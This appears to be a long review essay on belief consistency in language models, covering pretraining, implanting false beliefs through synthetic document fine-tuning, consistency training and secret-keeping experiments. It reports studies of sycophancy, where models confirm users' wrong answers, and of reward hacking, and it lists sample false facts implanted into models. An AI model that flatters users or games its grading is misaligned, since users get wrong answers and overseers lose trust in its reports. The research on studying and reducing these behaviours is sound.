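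### Authors who agree with themselves

The most direct pressure towards consistency comes from the text itself. Different authors often contradict each other, but one author seldom does so within a single document. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe a body of text as a mixture of authors with different beliefs:

P(text) = Σ over belief states w of P(w) × P(text given w).

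In the simplest version, authors write only sentences they believe. Suppose half believe that multivitamins help most healthy adults and half believe that they don't. Only a believer would open a document with "multivitamins help", so the opposite claim never appears later in that document. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the two claims equal probability at the start of a document, but once one has appeared, it gives the other zero probability.

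Pretraining pushes a model toward coherence within a document, because a claim that contradicts an earlier one is improbable for that reason alone, whichever of the two is true. Each new document may have a different author, so its first claim need not agree with the last document. Since a model continues a conversation as a single piece of text, pretraining should produce more consistency within conversations than between them.

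A similar calculation shows why tracking an author's reliability lowers a model's loss. Suppose half of all texts are truthful, and the other half contain answers picked at random from 100 possibilities. The formula in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives an average loss of 2.97 per answer for a model that has learned the right answers but can't tell which kind of text it is reading, and 2.30 for one that can. The second model would complete a truthful text correctly and an unreliable one at random, so here too the answers depend on the context.

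Real authors don't always avoid contradiction and redundancy, because they quote opponents, write dialogue and repeat themselves. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I have two cats". The next sentence is unlikely to be "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. The paper tests whether the probabilities that real models assign to pairs of sentences can be used to tell when one sentence implies the other.

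The models' probabilities predicted whether one sentence implied another better than chance, and usually more accurately in models that were better at predicting text. But the models mostly gave implied sentences a higher probability of following, whereas the theory predicted a lower one. Merrill and colleagues think this is because people often restate a point to explain or emphasise it. So models learn something about which claims belong together in a text, but they learn it from writers' habits, including repetition.

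The kind of text also seems to matter. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's belief stays the same as its context grows. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so a model could not appear consistent just by finding the right answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but continued pretraining on code and mathematics did. One possible reason is that later lines of a program or proof depend on earlier ones, so a contradiction is usually a mistake that the author corrects before publishing.

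The same training also increased the number of logical failures, so better logic doesn't explain the improvement. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent answers do not always go together.

Tsujimura and colleagues' result on size seems to conflict with that of Imran and colleagues, who found that larger pretrained models updated their probabilities more in line with Bayes' theorem. But Imran and colleagues compared separate instances, whereas Tsujimura and colleagues followed a single context as it grew. Accurate prediction could also account for much of the trend Imran and colleagues found, because larger models match the frequencies in their training text more closely, and the frequencies in any one body of text automatically satisfy Bayes' theorem.

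## How later training spreads, weakens or enforces consistency

Pretraining does not directly penalize contradictions between contexts, but some later training changes particular beliefs. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. If the model's beliefs are connected, its answers about burns in bakeries and wear on their ovens should change too. If it stores each answer separately, only its answers about cakes will change, and it will contradict itself more than before.

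### When training changes one belief

Knowledge editing means trying to change a single fact in a trained model. Mechanistic editing methods look for the parts of the network that hold the fact and alter only those. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier researchers mostly checked whether an edited model could recall the new fact and draw simple logical conclusions from it. The paper sets harder tests, in which the fact matters but the question never mentions it. In the cake example, a model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

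AlphaEdit, a leading mechanistic method, did badly on these tests. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without changing the model's other answers to match. The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaEdit because it changes one short statement at a time, and Slocum and colleagues had to break the whole stories they wanted to implant into single-sentence edits.

Synthetic document fine-tuning worked much better. In this method, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and developers train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 70B, training it on one claim at a time with 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The trained models used most of the claims in related tasks. They also usually defended the claims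 when told to reason from first principles, or when another model pointed out contradictions over four turns.

For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell the false ones from true statements. Both tests depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
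| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Found them |
| Claim against basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Found them |

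Stating a false fact in the prompt had a shallower effect. Models given a persuasive prompt used the fact in their work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training models on documents paired with prompts that state the facts. The resulting beliefs were firmer than those from prompting alone, but models still gave them up more easily when challenged than beliefs implanted by documents.

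The pattern in the table could arise because claims are harder to implant when they contradict the model's other beliefs, but frequency could explain it just as well. Pretraining text states the law of gravity far more often than it mentions Dustin Johnson's career. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to implant claims about facts that are equally common in the training text but differ in how many other facts depend on them.

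The failures are informative in another way. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training had left both laws in the model, and the type of question determined which one it used. (A model could also keep a false belief after noticing the conflict. One version of Qwen3 32B recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still recommended 450°F.)

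Where the method succeeded, ordinary truth probes classified the new claim as true and the old one as false. We would expect this from a model that removes contradictions, but the training documents may explain it instead. They are all based on a long description of a world in which the false fact is true, including supporting reasoning and likely consequences. The model may therefore have read that bakeries replace their ovens more often, rather than inferred it. Slocum and colleagues also found that training on varied documents spread a belief further than training on paraphrases of the description. A cleaner experiment would remove every mention of one consequence from the documents before training, then ask the model about it.

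### Beliefs behind first-person reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues came closer to that experiment in October 2026 with *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on Aaron Beck's theory in psychotherapy that one belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts to, copes with, remembers and explains events. They chose six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each, they wrote short reactions that a person with that belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. Almost none of the reactions named the belief. For each belief, they then trained a separate copy of each of ten models on about 343 reactions written from that belief.

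The test was a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. The model's choice was the reply it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. The share of replies matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%, on kinds of question the training had not included, such as how to cope with an event or why it happened. Copies trained on neutral reactions did not show this pattern.

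During training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no role, the effect was 44% to 88% as large as with the training prompt, so the belief extended beyond the trained persona but was weaker outside it.

The belief also affected the models' behavior. The "incapable" and "capable" copies were about equally accurate when they had to answer factual questions. When they could also say "I don't know", the incapable copies did so about three to six times as often on questions that both had answered correctly. The trained belief had spread far enough to conflict with the model's knowledge, and the training included nothing to resolve the conflict.

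The persona account can explain the spread without the model comparing claims, since the reactions all sound like one sort of character. The questionnaire may also overestimate how much the models learned. When Wu, Li and colleagues subtracted each reply's probability after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They did not test how the models responded to evidence against the belief.

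Mixing reactions from a second belief into the training data weakened the first belief more than mixing in neutral reactions did. In the pretraining experiments, by contrast, models could keep two conflicting systems. In the mixed data, every reaction followed the same prompt, so the model had few cues for when to use each belief.

### When the approved answer depends on the user

Training on people's ratings can reward a model for contradicting itself. Suppose half of all users think most healthy adults benefit from a daily multivitamin and half think they don't. Users approve of 90% of answers that match their view and 40% of answers that don't. If a model tells every user that most healthy adults don't benefit, users approve in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% of conversations. If it can work out each user's view and repeats it, they approve in 90%.

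The tendency to agree with users is called sycophancy. In this example, it arises because training adds up rewards over separate conversations, just as pretraining adds up loss over separate contexts. The model is no longer rewarded for contradicting itself if the conversations give no sign of the user's view, or if raters check the facts and mark down answers that flatter them.

Models still agree fairly often with users who are wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) added a user's preference for a wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 2 2B picked that answer 51% of the time, Gemma 3 27B 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14%. They cite earlier work in which sycophancy increased with model size and with training to follow instructions. In their own results, the larger Gemma models picked the user's answer less often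 than the smaller ones, perhaps partly because they could answer more of the questions correctly.

Sycophancy can also develop when every answer in the training data is correct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the assistant confirms it. Because the data contained no wrong proposals, training for accuracy made the models prone to confirming those too, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6. A model with this habit would contradict itself, telling one user that the answer is 8 and another that it is 6, depending on what each user proposed.

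Africa and Mani also sampled several answers from these models and trained the models further on whichever answer scored highest under a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Sycophancy increased again. This supports the argument about approval, although the models were already sycophantic and the experiment did not vary the users' opinions. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants comes from ratings.

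### Agreement does not identify the truth

Developers can also reward a model for giving answers that agree. This can be coherence pressure in the plainest sense, because the training compares one answer with another. But agreement alone doesn't determine which answer the model should keep, as three sets of answers to the same four claims show:

| Claim | Accurate model | Mixed model | Reversed model |
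|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is north of Madrid | True | True | False |
| Madrid is north of Oslo | False | False | True |
| Paris is north of Rome | True | True | False |
| Rome is north of Paris | False | True | True |
| Contradictory pairs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A training objective that counts only contradictions gives the reversed model a perfect score and the mixed model a lower one, even though the mixed model is right three times out of four. The mixed model could remove its contradiction by dropping either its claim about Paris or its claim about Rome, so every method that rewards consistency needs another criterion for choosing which belief to keep.

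### Matching answers across prompts

Irpan and colleagues let the answer to the plain question survive. Their training data consist of pairs of prompts, a clean one with just the question and a wrapped one that adds a misleading remark, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model first answers the clean prompt. It then trains to give the same answer to the wrapped one, with the loss

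loss = − Σ log p(next token of the clean answer, given the wrapped prompt and the answer so far).

A second version compares internal activity instead of words:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖².

Here h is the model's activity at a given layer and token, and h₀ is its activity on the clean prompt before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

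| Model | Before training | Matching words | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The gains carried over to test questions from a different collection than the training questions, but the misleading remarks were of the same kind as in training. Accuracy on the clean questions changed by at most 2.5 points.

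This is good evidence that coherence pressure can work without accuracy pressure, because the training used no correct answers. If the model's answer to the clean prompt was wrong, the training taught it to repeat the mistake. The model also didn't have to process the two prompts alike to answer them alike. In Gemma 3 4B, training on words pushed the internal activity for the two prompts further apart. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the version that trains on internal activity to other parts of the network and to other kinds of pressure, including prompts that try to draw out a different persona.

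Africa and Mani got the opposite result when they trained models that were already sycophantic. They tried seven consistency methods, including both methods from Irpan and colleagues, and sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Matching activity raised it by an average of 18.8 points. Matching words raised it by 10.0, though that increase could be due to chance. Even these models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, so the training spread the behaviour.

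The same two methods cut reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, whereas the hacks varied widely. Consistent behaviour is therefore different from consistent belief, because a model that agrees with everyone behaves the same way every time but contradicts itself from one user to the next.

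Rewarding agreement was not the only cause of these changes. When Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own most likely answers, without comparing or selecting answers, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, while sycophancy barely changed. Ordinary post-training seemed to protect against the rise in sycophancy. For two sizes of Llama 3.1, the consistency methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but had almost no average effect on the post-trained versions. So post-training, which usually includes training on people's preferences, does not always make sycophancy worse.

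### Learning from a coherent teacher

Bayesian fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a teacher program that updates its beliefs correctly, so the teacher program determines which belief the model keeps. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which the user preferred. The teacher program assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each round.

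Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the program's recommendations and another on the flights that users actually preferred. Both copies used the usual loss for predicting text, so only the target answers differed. On new conversations, the first copy agreed with the program's best recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

This measure favours the copy that trained on the program's answers, but that copy's mistakes also made more sense. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. The difference probably arises because a user's true choice in an early round is hard to predict, so training on it partly rewards lucky guesses, whereas the program always recommends what the evidence supports.

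Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either copy's accuracy, as Bayes' theorem requires. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues also found that the gains from Bayesian training carried over to new tasks. But the training never compared two of the model's own answers. The model learned to imitate a coherent program one answer at a time, which is closer to accuracy pressure, with the program's recommendation treated as the right answer.

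*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) trains a model without a teacher. Its loss penalises differences between the model's predictions a short way ahead and its predictions further ahead, which pushes the model towards a rule about changes of mind. A coherent forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance might later move to 80% or 40%, but the average of the credences it could move to, weighted by how likely each is, should still be 60%. The paper proves that a small enough loss keeps a model close to this rule and that, under further assumptions, the result extends to questions outside the training set.

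### Searching for answers that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use coherence to label training data that no person has labelled. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, starts with a list of claims and looks for the set of true and false labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i, given all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

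The sum measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from the others, and α sets the weight of this sum relative to contradictions. The search begins with a few random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely and repairs any resulting contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and usually rejects it otherwise. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

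The first part of the score can separate the accurate answers about Oslo and Paris from the reversed ones. Suppose a pretrained model predicts each accurate label from the other three with probability 0.9, but each reversed label with probability 0.6, because it already associates "true" with true statements. The log probabilities sum to 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42 for the accurate set and 4 × log 0.6 = −2.04 for the reversed one. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the accurate set's higher score comes from what the model learned in pretraining.

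Models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well on questions outside the training set as models fine-tuned on correct labels. They scored 90.9% against 92.0% at judging answers about common misconceptions, and 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to maths problems. At predicting which of two responses people would find more helpful and harmless, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

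Removing contradictions contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. Performance on the misconception questions was only moderately worse without that part of the score. It was essential for the helpfulness comparisons, because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues think the mutual predictability of the labels matters most.

The method can only find a pattern that already stands out to the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying failure with related methods, including a less compute-intensive substitute for Wen and colleagues' search. When the task was to say whether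 political statements were factually correct, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Those labels also fit together well, so a search for coherence does not rule them out.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this dependence on pretraining. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviours, and proves that increasing coherence improves answers when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well.

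### Penalties from decision theory

Andrews proposes a more thorough approach, with penalties that are zero exactly when a model's answers to a set of questions could all come from one coherent agent. The first builds on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The model gives probabilities for several events whose logical relationships are known, and the penalty is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against it:

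L = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (outcomeᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and outcomeᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. A bettor who sells the model half a unit of each bet collects 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. Exactly one bet wins, so the bettor pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.15 whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a bettor can make a guaranteed profit like this exactly when no probability distribution fits all the model's answers.

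The second penalty applies to choices and builds on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model with $8 to spend buys four apples when apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1. When the prices are swapped, it buys four loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $4, so no stable preference in which more is better explains both choices. Afriat's index is the fraction to which the budgets would have to shrink for the conflict to disappear. Here that is half, so the index is 0.5 and the penalty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Andrews adds a third penalty for choices that depend on beliefs and preferences together.

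All three would be forms of coherence pressure, but they wouldn't determine which belief survives. A model that was certain of all four reversed claims about Oslo and Paris would receive no penalty. Andrews acknowledges this and recommends using the penalties only alongside other training signals. The theorems also cover only the answers a model has given, so a perfect score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee coherence on the next.

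Andrews would apply the penalties across rewordings of a question but only within a single character, because it is unclear whether a model's probabilities should agree when it plays different characters. A model trained this way could still contradict itself when it switches characters.

Andrews has not trained a model with these penalties, so their effect on questions outside the training data is unknown. They would also have to improve on ordinary training for accuracy, which may already make a model more consistent. Andrews cites work by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly and found that its forecasts of related events became more consistent, although the training did not target consistency. A fair test would train one model this way and another with the penalties added, then compare them on events that neither had trained on.

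## What models do when both statements are in the same conversation

A model might also resolve a contradiction without further training, during a conversation where its earlier statements are still in its context. To do so, it has to notice the conflict, revise one of the statements and keep to the revision. Models can do well at one of these steps and badly at another.

### The same questions asked apart and together

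In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues compared answers from separate conversations with answers from a single one. They used 30 forecasting scenarios, ten for each of three rules, which covered reworded questions, negations and series of six increasingly strict thresholds. These are some of the answers from separate conversations:

| Model | One question | A related question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China will not: 88% |
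| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75% of Donbass: 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Direct conflict between India and Pakistan will cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027: 20% | The death toll will reach four figures: 10% |

When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, models broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, with the earlier answers still visible, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10% and Gemma broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved, but only the two stronger models became mostly coherent. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules but contradict themselves between conversations because they have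 no lasting representation that all their conversations share.

The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest deviation as a violation and sampled the answers with some randomness. A series of six thresholds contains 15 pairs of answers, so chance alone could easily put one pair in the wrong order.

A model can also become more consistent within a conversation without reconciling its beliefs. After answering 35%, it can subtract from 100% to answer the opposite question, or repeat 35% to answer a reworded one. If Gemini had started with the negated question about Taiwan, it might have said 88% and then 12%. Both conversations would be coherent, but their estimates of the chance of a blockade would differ by 23 percentage points. In each, the model would have fitted its second answer to its first without checking whether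 the first was right.

The order of the statements affects models' judgments, at least on moral questions. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about moral dilemmas with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each dilemma came with one consideration for an action and one against. Swapping their order changed the model's judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting them in two messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. Some of these changes may be noise, because commercial models' answers can vary slightly even on their least random setting.

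Filbry and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning in a game of twenty questions about animals, but not in the forecasting test, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed there. In the game, they asked each model how well an animal fitted all the answers so far, and compared this with what the model's separate answers about the same animal implied. The two diverged after a few questions without reasoning, but Gemma's stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions with it. Knowledge could explain part of this, because a model that reliably identifies dolphins as swimmers will give matching answers in both places even if it never compares them.

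### Noticing a contradiction

Models sometimes detect a contradiction internally without mentioning it in their answers. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of stories, one coherent and one with an event that didn't fit. Probes could reliably pick out the incoherent events from the models' internal activity, but the signal had disappeared by the end of the story. When the models were then asked to rate the story's coherence, their ratings did not separate the two versions well. Reasoning models had the same problem.

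The models were more sensitive to events that didn't suit the setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to a vegetarian character ordering a cheeseburger. Rain in the desert is odd to anyone who knows about deserts, whereas noticing the cheeseburger requires remembering what the story said about Mary. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge than on a model of the story's world. (The cheeseburger is also weaker as a contradiction, since vegetarians occasionally lapse.)

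These were other people's stories, and models might check their own statements more carefully. But GPT-4o also overlooked most of the contradictions when they were in its own prompt.

### Revising an answer that a user disputes

The simplest way to make a model choose between two conflicting statements is to tell it that its answer is wrong. Pal and colleagues did this with messages such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", which offer no evidence beyond the user's word. The model could keep its answer or accept the user's claim.

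How often a model should give in is debatable, but it should not give in more often when it is more confident. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* defines belief-consistency this way, and Pal and colleagues' score measures much the same thing. Suppose a model keeps 30% of its low-confidence answers, 50% of its medium-confidence answers and 90% of its high-confidence answers. Its score is 1, because the share it keeps rises with each level of confidence. If the share fell with each level instead, the score would be −1. The table gives scores on four sets of questions, about code, general facts, science and mathematics, with confidence measured from token probabilities.

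| Model | Average score | Lowest score on any set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | −0.89 |

On factual questions, Llama was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was. This result may be due as much to how confidence was measured as to the model, because Llama scored 0.64 on the same questions when Pal and colleagues measured confidence by sampling many answers. The score also doesn't measure how often a model abandons its answers overall, so a model that abandoned 95% of its doubtful answers and 94% of its confident ones could score 1.

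All the models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Telling Llama to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.75 when confidence was measured by sampling.

Models also revise their estimates badly when they receive real evidence. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, each model estimated a patient's risk from some of the measurements, then saw the rest in the same conversation and estimated again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. The models had to answer with a single letter, which left little room for reasoning.

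### The pull of an earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of advice on a model's answer from the effect of seeing its own first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma could see its first answer in half the trials, and in the other half an "xx" replaced it.

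Bayes' theorem determines how far the advice should move it. If Gemma is 75% confident in B and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A, its confidence in B should become

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 56%.

It should therefore become less sure but still choose B. If the adviser also chooses B, Gemma's confidence should rise to 87.5%.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and there was no opposing advice, Gemma never changed it. The earlier answer came from the same weights and the same question, so seeing it gave Gemma no new information about the city. This looks like pressure towards consistency within a conversation. But Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer, compared with advice that supported it. Kumaran and colleagues found the same two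 tendencies in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and argue that together they explain why models can seem both stubborn and easily swayed.

A model can be influenced by an earlier answer it never gave. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, with answers on a seven-point scale. They inserted a position the model had not taken and presented it as an earlier answer from the model, the user or another AI. The position generally influenced models more when it was attributed to them. A false record of what a model said can therefore pull it away from its usual view, which a process that protected the model's beliefs would not do.

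Wang and Koch also had models read arguments for positions at various distances from their own. Models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one four or more points away. This pattern did not appear on a small set of factual questions. On the moral questions, models made small concessions more readily than they reversed themselves, so they were least likely to settle a conflict in the other side's favour when it was a direct contradiction.

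### Keeping the same belief while answering repeatedly

A model can also change its mind when nobody objects and it learns nothing new. Suppose it has to answer the same question several times in a row, choosing A or B each time, and can see its previous answers. Its probabilities might move like this:

| Answers so far | Chance of this sequence | Probability that the next answer is A |
|---|---|---|
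| None | 100% | 60% |
| A | 60% | 70% |
| B | 40% | 45% |
| A, A | 42% | 76% |
| A, B | 18% | 56% |
| B, A | 18% | 56% |
| B, B | 22% | 36% |

After one answer, the average probability of A is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. After two, it is 0.42 × 76% + 0.18 × 56% + 0.18 × 56% + 0.22 × 36%, which is also 60%. From any point in the table, the average probability after the next answer equals the current probability. After a first answer of A, for example, the probability is 70%, and the average after the next answer is 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 56% = 70%. A process with this property is called a martingale, and a coherent forecaster's probabilities would have it.

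If the probability that the second answer is A were instead 90% after an A and 50% after a B, the average would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. The model would be more likely to answer A the second time than the first, just because it had already answered once.

*From Drift to Coherence* reports this kind of drift in Llama 3.1 8B, before any of the training described earlier. Llama's average probabilities on a common-sense question changed markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the model picks up how uncertain it is from its accumulated answers, since identical answers indicate a firm belief and mixed ones indicate doubt.

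Levelling off is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove that the model has become one. The overall average could stay at 60% while sequences that began with A kept drifting up and those that began with B kept drifting down.

The belief that emerged was also less accurate. Over long sequences, Llama's accuracy on the common-sense questions was 50%, compared with 78% when it answered once in the ordinary way. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. The unusual task may have contributed, because the prompt showed a mixed series of letters as an example of the format, but the paper argues that models used the example only for the layout.

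A model can follow the martingale rule perfectly and still not resolve a contradiction. For example, a model that follows the table and has answered A and then B still has a 44% chance of answering B next, so it can go on giving both answers.

### Keeping a secret

In those experiments, the model could read its earlier answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep to a choice they have never written down. A model received ten numbers or ten named things, such as animals, and had to pick one secretly. Another model then tried to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, Luo and colleagues copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the first model what it had picked, so the question didn't affect the game.

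Suppose the numbers include 48 and 70. The model says its number is even, and in the side branch it names 48. It then says the number is above 20, and in the next branch it names 70. Both statements are true of both numbers, so the guesser would never notice the switch.

By Luo and colleagues' summary, models changed their target in 16.77% to over 50% of turns. Individual results varied even more widely:

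| Model | Number game: turns with a new target | Number game: dialogues with a spoken contradiction | Named things: turns with a new target | Named things: dialogues with a spoken contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

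GPT-4o never contradicted itself in its answers, but it changed its secret number in over 40% of turns. Reasoning made DeepSeek's answers more consistent in both games but its secret number less stable. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The model may never have chosen a target, so "changing" it may be the wrong description. Without a written record, the model can respond to each side question by naming something that fits the conversation so far. When Luo and colleagues put the target in the context, the models kept to it. As in Filbry and colleagues' forecasting test, consistency seems to depend on what the conversation contains.

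Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its number, using a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities for the ten numbers moved away from those it gave at the start:

penalty = Σ over turns t of D(probabilities at turn t, probabilities at the start),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The share of turns with a new target fell from 37% to 14%. However, 95% of the games still contained at least one change, and the model still contradicted itself aloud in every game.

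Ordinary training on the side answers from games without spoken contradictions had the opposite effect. Spoken contradictions fell from 100% of games to 14%, but the model still changed its target in 32% of turns. Evidently, pressure to keep a belief stable can work separately from pressure to make statements agree.

### The essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that a language model reconciles its attitudes. The study adapted a version of Festinger's approach in which people write an essay against their own views. People who believe they chose to write the essay often shift towards its position, while people who were required to write it usually shift much less.

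In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, in the same conversation, Lehr and colleagues announced an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay. The model then rated Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision. Compared with the statistics essays, the favourable essays raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations and the critical ones lowered them by 1.8.

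The second study had 900 trials and varied the model's apparent freedom. In one version, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay. In the other, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had enough of the other.

| Essay | Shift when ordered | Shift when "free" to choose |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 2.0 | 2.7 |
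| Against Putin | 1.4 | 1.8 |

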